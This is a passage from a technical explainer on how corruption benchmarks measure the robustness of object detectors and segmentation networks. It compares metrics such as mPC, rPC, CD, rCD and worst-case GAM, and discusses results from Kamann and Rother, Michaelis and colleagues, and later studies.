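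Both measures adapt the Corruption Error and Relative Corruption Error of ImageNet-C, where the reference is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than added brightness does. They introduced the relative version because a classifier that is excellent on clean images but deteriorates sharply under corruption may still make fewer errors overall than a mediocre one that corruption hardly affects. In that case, the plain measure favours the first classifier.

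Two models that Kamann and Rother tested on Cityscapes show how widely the measures' results can differ. One is PSPNet, a large segmentation network. The other, used here as the reference, is DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet-V2, a small backbone for devices with little computing power. The corrupted score is the average over five levels of Gaussian blur.

| | PSPNet | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU | 78.8% | 72.0% |
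| mIoU under Gaussian blur | 53.9% | 49.1% |
| Degradation under blur | 46.1% | 50.9% |
| Points lost to blur | 24.9 | 22.9 |
| Share of clean mIoU kept | 68.4% | 68.2% |

PSPNet's CD is 46.1 / 50.9 = 91%, so its error on blurred images is lower than the reference model's. Its rCD is 24.9 / 22.9 = 109%, so blur lowers its score more. Both models keep practically the same share of their clean score, which is rPC for a single corruption. PSPNet is the better choice for blurred images, but only because its clean score is higher. Kamann and Rother mostly rely on CD because it reflects absolute performance.

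rCD subtracts the clean degradation at every level, although the published formula has no brackets after the summation signs and could be read as subtracting it only once. Kamann and Rother report an rCD of 116.8% for PSPNet under Gaussian blur, with ICNet, a fast segmentation network, as the reference. Subtracting at every level gives about 117% from the rounded scores, whereas subtracting once gives 86%.

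rCD becomes unstable when the reference model loses almost no accuracy. Under the simulated lens blur, the mIoU of ICNet, the reference model, falls by only 0.7 points, from 65.9% to 65.2%. DilatedNet loses 7.5 points, and its rCD is 1,118%, although its CD is only 112%. Kamann and Rother exclude this blur when they average CD and rCD, because differences of a few tenths of a point would otherwise have a large effect.

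The choice of reference model also affects how much each corruption counts in the average. For a single corruption, every model's error is divided by the same number, so the order of the models stays the same. In an average over corruptions, each point of error counts for more where the reference model does well. MobileNet-V2 has a degradation of 48.3% under added brightness and 86.3% under snow, so with it as the reference, a point of mIoU lost to brightness raises the mean CD 1.8 times as much as a point lost to snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. Such a baseline would give every corruption the same weight, and the order of models would then match their average scores.

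*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate one sensor's reading from other data, takes a related approach. Its reference is a predictor that always outputs the mean, so corruption cannot affect its output. The paper also uses the names mPC and rPC, but for prediction errors, so lower values are better, unlike in the detection benchmarks.

### The weights inside an average

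Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody knows these frequencies for every camera, so the benchmarks give all corruptions equal weight. In mPC, frost counts as much as motion blur, even for a car driven only in warm countries.

Equal weights also give more influence to the kinds of damage with the most entries on the list. Noise accounts for three of the 15 corruptions in the detection benchmarks and five of the 19 in Kamann and Rother's set, so a general weakness against noise worsens three or five of the results that go into a model's average.

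The weight given to each corruption in the average can reverse a ranking. GSCNN, a segmentation network that processes object outlines separately, has the highest clean mIoU in Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, at 80.9%, but noise affects it badly. Its mIoU averaged over all 19 corruptions is 41.7%, compared with 42.9% for DeepLabv3+ with the ResNet-101 backbone. If the five kinds of noise count as a single corruption, GSCNN is ahead by 49.1% to 48.0%.

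The average also gives every severity level equal weight, so it can hide how detectors differ across levels. Suppose one detector has APs of 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30% at levels 1 to 5, and another has 60, 55, 45, 25 and 15%. Both average 40%, but the second scores 10 points higher at the mildest level and half as high at the most severe. *RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for detecting how people interact with objects, raises this objection to plain averages. It reports a plain average, called the Mean Robustness Index, alongside a Composite Robustness Index that penalises scores that fluctuate across levels.

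Some researchers use only some of the severity levels. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tests detectors on two sets of corrupted infrared images and reports mPC at level 5 for one set and level 2 for the other. These figures are averaged over corruptions but not over severity levels, so they can't be compared with an mPC over all five levels.

Kamann and Rother average noise over only the first three levels, citing its severe effect, and most other corruptions over all five. On Cityscapes, the signal-to-noise ratio for Gaussian noise is 13.2 at level 1, 6.8 at level 3 and 1.7 at level 5, apparently in decibels. There is a case for leaving out the top levels, because once every model's mIoU is close to zero, every degradation is close to 100%, and the ratio of two models' degradations is little help in judging which is more robust.

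Averaging noise over only levels 1 to 3 makes it look less harmful than a five-level average would. DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71, the strongest backbone in the study, averages 14.9% under Gaussian noise at those three levels. If it scores no higher at levels 4 and 5, its five-level average is between 8.9% and 14.9%. For Kamann and Rother's own noise model, where the three-level average is 50.2%, the same assumption gives a range of 30.1% to 50.2%. A table that places these three-level averages next to five-level averages for blur or fog therefore understates the difference between noise and the other corruptions.

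### The worst case

An average can also conceal a complete failure under one corruption. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, therefore report the lowest score as well. Their Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) is the lowest mIoU over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at one severity level:

$$\mathrm{GAM}_s = \min_{c}\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{c,s}$$

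They use level 3, written as GAM₃, because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Across their segmentation models, GAM₃ correlates very highly with the average over corruptions at the same level, and it correlates with scores in real bad weather slightly better than that average does. They conclude that the two measures are interchangeable.

That may hold for a broad ranking of many models, but not for every pair. In Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 averages 46.8% over the 19 corruptions, slightly more than the 46.0% of the smaller Xception-41. But Xception-71's lowest score for any corruption is 10.8%, under impulse noise, while Xception-41's is 17.0%, under Gaussian noise. These scores are averages over several levels, so they aren't GAM values, but the same reversal can occur at a single level.

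A minimum depends on which corruptions are tested. Adding a corruption lowers it, sometimes sharply, only if the new one is harsher than all the others. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) extends GAM to object detection by taking the lowest mAP. It also tests detectors on eight "3D" corruptions from a set designed to account for scene depth. The minimum over all 23 corruptions cannot be higher than the minimum over the original 15. GAM also doesn't show which corruption produced the minimum, so two models with the same value may fail in quite different conditions.

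### The same ratio under another name

Some recent segmentation work has returned to rPC, the simple ratio used for detection, with mIoU in place of AP. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Hamscher, Heinert et al., 2025) defines a Robustness Score as the average mIoU over all corruptions and levels divided by the clean mIoU.

Stylised training can also be applied to segmentation, with different patches of one image imitating different paintings. On Cityscapes, the score of a DeepLabV3+ model rose from 27.1% to 53.9% with 16 patches per image. The score of SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation model, rose from 32.5% to 57.8% with four patches. Part of each increase comes from a drop in clean mIoU, which is the score's denominator. Clean AP also fell for the stylised detectors.

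These percentages aren't comparable with rPC on COCO-C or with any ratio computed from Kamann and Rother's scores. Hamscher and colleagues use a different set of corruptions, including contrast reduction, uniform noise and filters that remove fine or coarse detail, and the number of strengths varies from one corruption to another. Some of the listed strengths, such as a contrast factor of 1 and a noise range of 0, leave the image unchanged, and including them in the average raises the score.

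### Which question does each measure answer?

| Measure | Better if | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | higher | How well does the model work on good pictures? |
| mPC | higher | How well does it work on corrupted pictures, on average? |
| rPC, Robustness Score | higher | What share of its clean score does it keep? |
| CD | lower | How large is its error under a corruption, compared with a reference model's? |
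| rCD | lower | How many points does it lose to a corruption, compared with a reference model? |
| GAM | higher | How well does it work under the corruption that harms it most, at a given level? |

For someone choosing a model to install in a car, the clean score, mPC and GAM matter most, because they describe how well it will perform. The relative measures are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method has reduced the effect of corruption or produced a better model overall. A reader can calculate mPC, rPC and GAM from the clean score and the 75 corrupted scores. CD and rCD also require the same scores for a reference model.

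## How far does the accuracy of object detectors fall?

In the first results for the three detection benchmarks, from 2019, an ordinary detector kept between a third and 60% of its score on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the image that may contain an object, then decides what each region shows and adjusts the box around it. Its backbone was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, combined with a feature pyramid. The pyramid supplies features at several resolutions, which helps the detector find both small and large objects.

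Michaelis and colleagues downloaded trained models for COCO from mmdetection, an open-source toolbox, and trained their own for PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes on the clean training images. They ran every model under all 75 conditions. They also tested Mask R-CNN, which outputs masks as well as boxes.

### The 2019 scores

| Benchmark | Model | Output | Clean score | mPC | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
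| Pascal-C (AP50) | Faster R-CNN | boxes | 80.5% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| COCO-C (AP) | Faster R-CNN | boxes | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50.2% |
| COCO-C (AP) | Mask R-CNN | boxes | 37.3% | 18.7% | 50.1% |
| COCO-C (AP) | Mask R-CNN | masks | 34.2% | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | Faster R-CNN | boxes | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | Mask R-CNN | boxes | 37.5% | 11.7% | 31.1% |
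| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | Mask R-CNN | masks | 32.7% | 10.0% | 30.5% |

AP falls when a detector misses objects, but also when its boxes fit less well or when it gives high confidence scores to objects that aren't there. A halved AP therefore doesn't mean that the detector finds half as many objects.

ResNet-50 was a modest backbone even in 2019. The 12 detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO-C without stylised training kept between 49.7% and 64.7% of their accuracy on clean images. The model that kept the most had a stronger backbone and additional training data. Only that model and a Faster R-CNN with a larger, modified backbone (61.6%) clearly exceeded the range of 30% to 60% that the paper's abstract gives for all the benchmarks.

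Corruption lowers mask scores about as much as box scores. Mask R-CNN keeps 50.1% of its box score and 49.1% of its mask score on COCO-C, and the two shares are also within a point of each other on Cityscapes-C. The difference is similarly small for two stronger models on COCO-C. This suggests that most of the loss occurs before the model draws an outline. Both scores require the model to find the object first, and the mask score would fall much further than the box score if corruption mainly spoiled the outlines of objects that the model had already found.

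### The fall from level 1 to level 5

The mPC doesn't show how accuracy falls as the corruption gets more severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Hübner and Arens, 2026) reports the accuracy of four newer detectors on COCO images at each severity level. All four lose accuracy steadily as severity rises, and their curves have a similar shape. Accuracy also falls with severity for most of the individual corruptions, which agrees with the results from 2019.

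Some of the shape of the 2019 curves follows from the averages alone. If a detector lost the same number of points at every level, starting from its clean score, its average loss over the five levels would equal its loss at level 3, and its loss at level 5 would be five thirds of that. Faster R-CNN loses 18.1 points on average on COCO-C, so under this assumption it would lose 30.2 points by level 5, leaving an AP of 6.1%. The same calculation for Pascal-C gives an AP50 of 27.3% at level 5.

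On Cityscapes-C (detection), the score cannot fall by the same amount at each level. If it did, the average loss of 24.2 points would mean a loss of 40.3 points at level 5, but the clean score is only 36.4. The drops must therefore become smaller at some point before the top level. If the average score never rises from one level to the next, the detector must have lost at least 16 points, or 44% of its clean score, by level 3. This minimum assumes a score of zero at levels 4 and 5.

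The elastic transform is an exception to the steady fall. Becker and colleagues found that its effect on detectors is irregular because it skews the whole image far more at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. More generally, damage does not increase by a fixed amount from one level to the next, so a bend in an accuracy curve can come from the corruption's settings as well as from the detector.

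Becker and colleagues observe that modern detectors sometimes remain fairly stable over the five standard severity levels and then deteriorate sharply beyond them. A good score at level 5 is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle stronger corruption.

### Why does Cityscapes lose the most?

Michaelis and colleagues contrast the "rather simple images" of PASCAL VOC with those of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects. The order of the three results fits this explanation, since COCO objects are also smaller on average than PASCAL VOC objects. But the three tests differ in other ways that could produce the same order.

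Scoring is one of them. Pascal-C uses AP50, whereas the other two benchmarks use the stricter AP. If a predicted box has the right size but lies $d$ pixels to one side of an object $w$ pixels wide, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

and the box passes a threshold $t$ as long as

$$d \le w\,\frac{1-t}{1+t}$$

At an IoU threshold of 50%, a box can be off by a third of the object's width and still count as correct. The margin falls to a seventh at 75% and 1/39 at 95%. A corruption that makes boxes slightly less accurate can therefore lower AP without changing AP50. This probably explains part of the difference between the 60% on Pascal-C and the 50% on COCO-C.

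Faster R-CNN loses more accuracy on Cityscapes-C than on COCO-C. Its AP falls from 36.4% on clean Cityscapes images to an average of 12.2% on corrupted ones, and from 36.3% to 18.2% on COCO. Both benchmarks use AP, so the scoring can't explain the difference. The cause must lie in the images, the objects or the training.

Small objects are a plausible cause, as the formula above shows. Suppose blurred edges cause the detector's boxes to be 5 pixels off. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide, the IoU is 15/25 = 0.60, and the box counts as correct at three of the ten thresholds in AP. For a car 200 pixels wide, the IoU is 195/205 = 0.95, and the box counts at all ten. The pedestrian may also disappear altogether, because the strongest defocus blur averages over a disc 21 pixels wide, which is wider than the pedestrian.

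The same blur is wider in the COCO images the detector receives than in the Cityscapes frames, so wider blur can't be the reason for the larger loss on Cityscapes. COCO images are enlarged to a shorter side of 800 pixels. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels grows by a factor of 1.67, which widens a 21-pixel blur to 35 pixels. Cityscapes frames keep their full height of 1,024 pixels, so the blur stays 21 pixels wide.

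Training data may also play a part. The Cityscapes training set has 2,975 street scenes from a car-mounted camera in mild conditions, while COCO has about 118,000 training photographs from many cameras and in all kinds of light. A detector trained on less varied images may lose more accuracy with any change in image quality. The 2019 results can't separate this effect from that of object size, because the two datasets differ in both.

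A cleaner test would stay within one dataset and compare small and large objects under the same corruption. COCO's scoring rules include separate AP scores for small objects (area below 32 × 32 pixels), medium objects, and large objects (area above 96 × 96 pixels). *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports all three for its detectors on COCO, and its data are public, so researchers can make the comparison without running the models again. They should compare the share of the clean score that each size group keeps, as well as the points it loses, because small objects usually start from a much lower clean score.

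### Detectors measured in 2025 and 2026

Faster R-CNN is an old design, and detectors have changed considerably since 2019. Many now use transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. The DETR family uses a transformer to output a set of boxes directly. Open-vocabulary detectors accept object names as text, so they can search for classes outside a fixed list.

DetecBench, the detection half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, is the largest of the newer studies. It covers 61 detectors, including DETR-type models such as DINO and DDQ-DETR and the open-vocabulary models GLIP and MM Grounding DINO. Its main finding on COCO is that scores on clean images have risen over the years while robustness has improved more slowly. DetecBench measures robustness to corruption with GAM, the worst-case score at one severity level.

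DetecBench doesn't produce an mPC over 75 conditions. The study reports 4,087 evaluations of detectors, an average of 67 per model, including adversarial attacks. If each evaluation is one model under one condition, this is too few for a full run of COCO-C on every detector. A GAM value also can't be compared directly with Faster R-CNN's mPC of 18.2%, because GAM is a minimum, which is lower than an average over the same scores.

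In DetecBench, GLIP, MM Grounding DINO, DINO and DDQ-DETR are among the few detectors that combine a high score on clean images with good resistance to adversarial attacks, though only with large backbones. This is not evidence that they cope well with noise or snow.

The self-awareness study by Becker and colleagues tests YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m, YOLO11-m and RT-DETR-l. YOLO is a family of fast detectors that predict all boxes in a single pass, and RT-DETR is a fast member of the DETR family of transformers. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are older than the measurements. The steady fall described above applies to RT-DETR-l as well as to the three YOLO models.

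This study used all five levels but applied only one type of corruption to each image, rotating through the types across the dataset. With 19 corruptions, each would affect about 260 of the 5,000 COCO validation images. A detector then needs six runs, one per level and one on the clean images, instead of 76. The comparison between levels is fair because each image has the same type of corruption at every level. But the resulting mAP isn't an mPC, because the scoring program ranks boxes from noisy, blurred and foggy images in a single list. If noise lowers a detector's confidence scores more than fog does, this affects the order of the boxes and therefore the mAP.

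COCO-Degradation, a separate test by Becker and colleagues, is closer to the original protocol. It runs the same four detectors on all 5,000 images with 19 corruptions at five levels. The resulting 95 conditions are the 75 of COCO-C plus 20 from the four validation corruptions. Becker and colleagues plot a separate curve for each corruption instead of giving a single average, and they intend the comparison to check that the trends hold across designs, not to rank the detectors.

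| Study | Detectors | Conditions | All 75? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | 12 on COCO-C | 15 corruptions at five levels | yes | average AP (mPC) |
| *SemSegBench & DetecBench* | 61 | standard and 3D corruptions, scored at one level | no | lowest mAP (GAM) |
| Becker and colleagues, self-awareness study | four | one corruption per image, five levels | no | mAP and AP50 at each level |
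| Becker and colleagues, COCO-Degradation | four | 19 corruptions at five levels | yes, plus 20 more | mAP for each corruption and level |

COCO-Degradation includes 24 distortions from research on image quality, designed to cover the range of damage that people notice in pictures. At the same nominal level, these generally reduce YOLOv10-m's accuracy less than the corruptions of COCO-C do. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the corruption benchmarks being stress tests that deliberately destroy much of the image. A detector that loses half its score on COCO-C therefore won't necessarily lose as much with an ordinary bad camera.

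The test also has a third group of 16 camera and system failures, such as a damaged sensor or a faulty cable. Some of these cause abrupt failures unlike any in the standard set, so a detector whose accuracy falls steadily on COCO-C may still fail abruptly when its camera breaks.

### Missed objects, wrong classes and loose boxes

On a corrupted image, a detector can miss an object, give it the wrong class, draw a box that doesn't fit, or report an object that doesn't exist. Missing a pedestrian may be dangerous when driving, while a box a few pixels too wide is usually harmless.

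AP combines all of them in one number. Suppose the test images contain ten cars, and on clean images a detector finds eight of them with almost perfect boxes and no false alarms. The next table shows how different kinds of failure would change its AP for cars.

| Effect of the corruption | AP50 for cars | AP for cars |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 80% |
| the detector misses four of the eight cars | 40% | 40% |
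| it labels four of the eight as trucks | 40% | 40% |
| it finds all eight, but each box has an IoU of only 0.67 | 80% | 32% |

Missing cars and mislabelling them as trucks lower the score for cars by the same amount. Mislabelling may also lower the score for trucks, but once a benchmark averages over classes, a reader can't tell which error caused the drop. Loose boxes lower AP but leave AP50 unchanged.

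On Pascal-C, the AP50 of Faster R-CNN falls from 80.5% to 48.6%. Becker and colleagues plotted AP50 and the stricter mAP for their four detectors, and both decline as severity rises. Slightly loose boxes can't cause the drop in AP50. The detectors must be missing objects, confusing classes, producing confident false alarms, or placing boxes so badly that they overlap the object by less than half. Becker and colleagues note that a severely damaged image may produce few or no detections, which points to missed objects at the higher severity levels.

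AP may understate how many objects a deployed system would miss. Becker and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.1%, and a correct box with a confidence of 5% can still raise AP if few false alarms rank above it. A car that discards boxes below 50% confidence would not react to that box. If corruption pushes the confidence of correct boxes below that threshold, the car misses those objects even though the benchmark still counts them as detected.

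The elastic transform moves objects without moving their true boxes, so some correct detections are counted as errors. At level 1, the skew can shift parts of a 640-pixel-wide image sideways by up to about 64 pixels. That is more than a third of the width of any object narrower than 192 pixels, so by the formula above, a perfect box around such an object in its new position counts as a false alarm and a miss, even at the 50% threshold. Every detector's mPC includes this loss.

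### Does the detector notice?

A fall in accuracy is less dangerous if the detector's confidence falls with it, because a car could then slow down or hand over control. Becker and colleagues tested whether confidence can serve as a warning. For several detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, they calculated a score for each image from its top three detections and measured how well the score separated corrupted images from clean ones.

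The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The confidence score that worked best at level 5, from a version of RetinaNet, performed as follows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a RetinaNet detector | 52.9% | 56.9% | 61.5% | 69.7% | 77.7% |
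| Separate damage monitor on YOLOv10-m | 88.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 95.3% | 97.1% |

At level 1, the detector's confidence is hardly better than guessing for telling corrupted images from clean ones. Even at level 5, the clean image looks more likely to be corrupted in more than a fifth of comparisons between a clean image and a corrupted one. This is partly because an image with no detections could show an empty road or be too damaged to use.

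The second row shows the method that Becker and colleagues propose. They attach an extra branch to the detector's backbone and train it to produce similar features for images with the same damage, whatever the images show. The warning score is the distance between an image's features and the average features of clean images. They trained the branch on a different set of distortions from the test corruptions, although some kinds, such as blur and noise, occur in both.

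The monitor detects damage to the image rather than errors by the object detector. Becker and colleagues compared the two for YOLOv10-m, using the 24 image-quality distortions at five levels. Distortions that the monitor detected more easily generally caused a larger drop in mAP, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because the monitor is already close to 100% for many distortions whose effects on accuracy differ widely. The link is even weaker for a single image, because a detector may find every object in a damaged picture and miss one in a clean picture.

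## How far does the accuracy of segmentation models fall?

On corrupted street scenes, the 12 segmentation networks in Kamann and Rother's study keep between 44% and 60% of their clean mIoU on average. Six of the 12 are versions of DeepLabv3+ with different backbones: the small MobileNet-V2, two sizes of ResNet and three sizes of Xception.

The backbone of DeepLabv3+ turns the image into a coarser grid of features. A second stage processes this grid at several scales using atrous convolutions, which are filters that skip neighbouring positions and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights. A decoder then combines the result with finer features from an early part of the backbone and outputs a label for every pixel.

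The other six networks are FCN8s, DilatedNet, ICNet, ResNet-38, PSPNet and GSCNN. Kamann and Rother trained FCN8s and all the DeepLabv3+ versions themselves, and used mostly public weights for the rest. Their DeepLabv3+ models fell short of the published scores on clean images. They suspect this is because their hardware limited them to training on crops of 513 by 513 pixels instead of the recommended 769 by 769. It is therefore fairer to compare the six DeepLabv3+ backbones with each other than with the other networks.

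### Scores on Cityscapes

Clean mIoU ranges from 65.9% for ICNet to 80.9% for GSCNN. Kamann and Rother publish a score for each corruption, and a plain average of the 19 scores gives the following results for four of the networks:

| Model | Clean mIoU | Average over 19 corruptions | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6% | 46.8% | 31.8 | 59.5% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 36.4 | 52.5% |
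| GSCNN | 80.9% | 41.7% | 39.2 | 51.5% |
| FCN8s, VGG-16 | 66.7% | 29.3% | 37.4 | 43.9% |

Of the 12 models, Xception-71 has the highest average and FCN8s the lowest. The scores for the five kinds of noise cover only levels 1 to 3. Including levels 4 and 5 would lower the averages by at most 3.1 points, even if every model scored zero at those levels. The random draws in the noise also have little effect on the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points of mIoU or less.

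### PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K

Kamann and Rother also trained and tested DeepLabv3+ on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012 and on ADE20K. They applied their simulated lens blur only to Cityscapes, so the next table leaves it out and averages over the other 18 corruptions. Each cell gives the clean mIoU, the average mIoU under corruption and the share of clean mIoU retained.

| Backbone | Cityscapes | PASCAL VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
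|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 → 38.3 (50%) | 69.6 → 48.6 (70%) | 37.4 → 20.7 (55%) |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 → 41.1 (53%) | 70.3 → 51.3 (73%) | 38.1 → 21.7 (57%) |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 → 45.1 (57%) | 76.7 → 60.3 (79%) | 42.4 → 27.4 (65%) |

All three backbones keep the largest share of their accuracy on PASCAL VOC and the smallest on Cityscapes. Detectors also lose a larger share of their score on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC.

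Much of the gap between the datasets comes from noise. Under the five kinds of noise, Xception-71 keeps 80% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 62% on ADE20K and 35% on Cityscapes. When the noise corruptions are excluded, it keeps 78% on PASCAL VOC and about 66% on both ADE20K and Cityscapes.

At the same severity level, Gaussian noise leaves Cityscapes images noisier than PASCAL VOC images. Kamann and Rother measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is lower when the noise is stronger relative to the image. It is 13.2, 9.9 and 6.8 at levels 1 to 3 on Cityscapes, and 12.4, 9.8 and 7.3 at levels 3 to 5 on PASCAL VOC. The mildest three levels on Cityscapes are therefore about as noisy as the strongest three on PASCAL VOC, probably because the street scenes are darker and the same noise is larger relative to their pixel values.

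Blur reduces Xception-71's accuracy least on Cityscapes, probably because a blur of the same width in pixels is milder on that dataset's large frames. Across motion, defocus, glass and Gaussian blur, the model keeps an average of 76% of its clean accuracy on Cityscapes, 70% on PASCAL VOC and 56% on ADE20K.

Image content probably matters too. Kamann and Rother call PASCAL VOC less complex than Cityscapes and note that hardly any of its images contain classes that cover only small, distant regions.

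### Errors in the labelled picture

On blurred street scenes, the models miss more of the pixels that belong to a class and wrongly assign more pixels to it. The errors affect distant objects most. The models merge people far from the camera into the background or confuse them with riders, a separate Cityscapes class for people on bicycles and motorcycles. In one of Kamann and Rother's examples, Xception-71 labels most riders and pedestrians correctly on the clean image, but on the blurred version it labels riders as pedestrians and large areas of road as pavement.

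Labelling a rider as road is much more dangerous than labelling them as a pedestrian, because a car would still treat a pedestrian as a person to avoid, even if it misjudged how fast they will move. The mIoU doesn't distinguish between these errors, because a missed rider pixel counts against the rider class whichever wrong label it receives.

Xception-71 loses 31.8 points of mIoU on average, and at least seven of the 19 classes must contribute to that drop. Each class makes up one nineteenth of the score, so losing a class completely lowers mIoU by at most 5.3 points. Errors on distant people therefore can't account for the whole drop.

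Strong noise damages the segmentation of most of the image. Kamann and Rother show two noisy versions of a street scene on which Xception-71 has an mIoU below 15%. Over a full test set with 19 classes, a model would score 15% if its IoU were 95% on three classes and zero on the other 16.

### Newer networks

The largest later study is SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*. It covers 76 models, from the early U-Net to recent designs such as Mask2Former and InternImage. The models were trained and tested on images from ADE20K, Cityscapes or PASCAL VOC 2012. A separate comparison uses photographs of real bad weather from a fourth dataset, ACDC.

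SemSegBench applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions only at level 3. It reports 2,052 evaluations, or 27 per model, including adversarial attacks. Testing all five levels would take 75 runs per model for the corruptions alone. Its main measure, GAM₃, is the lowest mIoU across the 15 corruptions.

On ADE20K, newer networks score higher on clean images, but their worst-case scores have not risen at the same rate. SemSegBench finds that InternImage is the most robust to corruption, though even its score drops significantly. DeepLabV3, the predecessor of the network that did best in Kamann and Rother's study, performs poorly under corruption.

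The strength of the link between robustness and clean accuracy is less certain. The paper reports "some correlation" between clean mIoU and GAM₃ in its discussion of the ADE20K results, but calls the correlation strong in its summary table. "Some correlation" seems safer because DeepLabV3 is an exception.

The study also finds that models with transformer backbones are significantly more robust than those with convolutional ones. However, it lists InternImage as a transformer, and InternImage's core operation is a deformable convolution, a filter whose sampling points shift depending on the image. If the comparison also groups InternImage with the transformers, part of the advantage credited to them comes from a convolutional network.

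Mask2Former predicts a set of regions and classifies each one, instead of classifying every pixel separately. On clean images, it scores higher with transformer backbones than with convolutional ones. It has far fewer parameters than InternImage but is more robust to adversarial attacks, though not necessarily to corruptions. Across all the models, parameter count correlates only weakly with robustness to corruption.

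Networks that do well on clean ADE20K images also do well on clean Cityscapes images, with no outliers, but their GAM₃ scores on the two datasets are only weakly correlated. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* suggests that later studies can save computing time by testing on fewer datasets, especially for clean accuracy. Robustness is still worth testing on every relevant dataset, because a network that withstands corruption on ADE20K may not do so on street scenes.

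### Segment Anything and open-vocabulary models

The networks above learn a fixed list of classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or a box, but doesn't name it, so it has no class-averaged mIoU to compare with the scores above. The marks also make the task easier. If a tester derives them from the true labels, they give SAM each object's location, so it doesn't have to find a distant pedestrian on its own.

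SAM 3, a later version, also accepts text, so it can segment every region that matches a word such as "building". This allows open-vocabulary segmentation, in which the user supplies the class names when running the model. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on aerial and satellite images and introduced a corruption benchmark for it, RS-OVSS-C, which applies six families of corruption, including noise and blur, to eight datasets.

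Song and colleagues improve the text without changing the model. A class name may miss regions that look unusual, while a longer description may also match regions of another class. For example, a description of rooftops could recover missed buildings but might also match part of a road. They therefore run SAM 3 on unlabelled images from the target dataset, divided into five groups. They keep an extra description only if, in at least four groups, it adds new regions and takes no pixels that the model reliably assigns to another class. They then search for a small combination of descriptions that work well together.

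Averaged over the eight datasets, the method's mIoU is 57.3% on clean images and 54.7% on corrupted ones. It keeps 95% of its clean score, compared with 60% for the best network in Kamann and Rother's study. The two tests use different images, classes and corruptions, and the corruptions in RS-OVSS-C may do less damage, so these results don't show that SAM 3 is more robust than DeepLabv3+. Running DeepLabv3+ on RS-OVSS-C, or SAM 3 on Cityscapes-C (segmentation), would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the test.

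Song and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. They cite an earlier study by Qiao and colleagues, who tested the original SAM under common corruptions, style changes, partly hidden images and adversarial attacks.

### Does segmentation lose more than detection?

How far accuracy falls depends on the dataset and on whether one measures the drop in percentage points or as a share of clean accuracy. The next table compares Faster R-CNN with DeepLabv3+, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. The detection scores cover all 15 corruptions, and the segmentation scores cover the 12 common to both sets.

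| Test | Score | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C (detection) | AP | 36.4% | 12.2% | 24.2 | 33% |
| Cityscapes-C (segmentation) | mIoU | 76.6% | 34.8% | 41.8 | 45% |
| Pascal-C (VOC 2007) | AP50 | 80.5% | 48.6% | 31.9 | 60% |
| Corrupted VOC 2012 | mIoU | 69.6% | 45.1% | 24.5 | 65% |

The segmentation model keeps a larger share of its score than the detector on both Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, though the difference is slight on PASCAL VOC. It loses more points than the detector on Cityscapes but fewer on PASCAL VOC. The segmentation scores for noise exclude severity levels 4 and 5. If mIoU were zero at those levels, the segmentation model would keep 44% of its score on Cityscapes and 59% on PASCAL VOC, where the detector keeps 60%.

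rPC is the share of its clean-image accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images. It is computed from AP for detection and from mIoU for segmentation. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the same damage to an image affects AP and mIoU differently.

One difference is the classes that count. Road, sky and buildings cover large areas and are comparatively easy to label, but a detector gets no credit for them. Suppose a segmentation model has the following IoUs:

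| | Road | Sky | Car | Person | Mean of all four | Mean of car and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | 94% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 80% |
| Corrupted | 90% | 86% | 45% | 23% | 61% | 34% |

The model keeps 69% of its mIoU over all four classes, but only 43% over the two that a detector would have to find. In Cityscapes, 11 of the 19 classes are neither people nor vehicles, although some of these, such as poles and traffic signs, are small and hard to label. The large classes protect the mIoU less under strong noise, because it can drop below 15% only if the model also fails on them.

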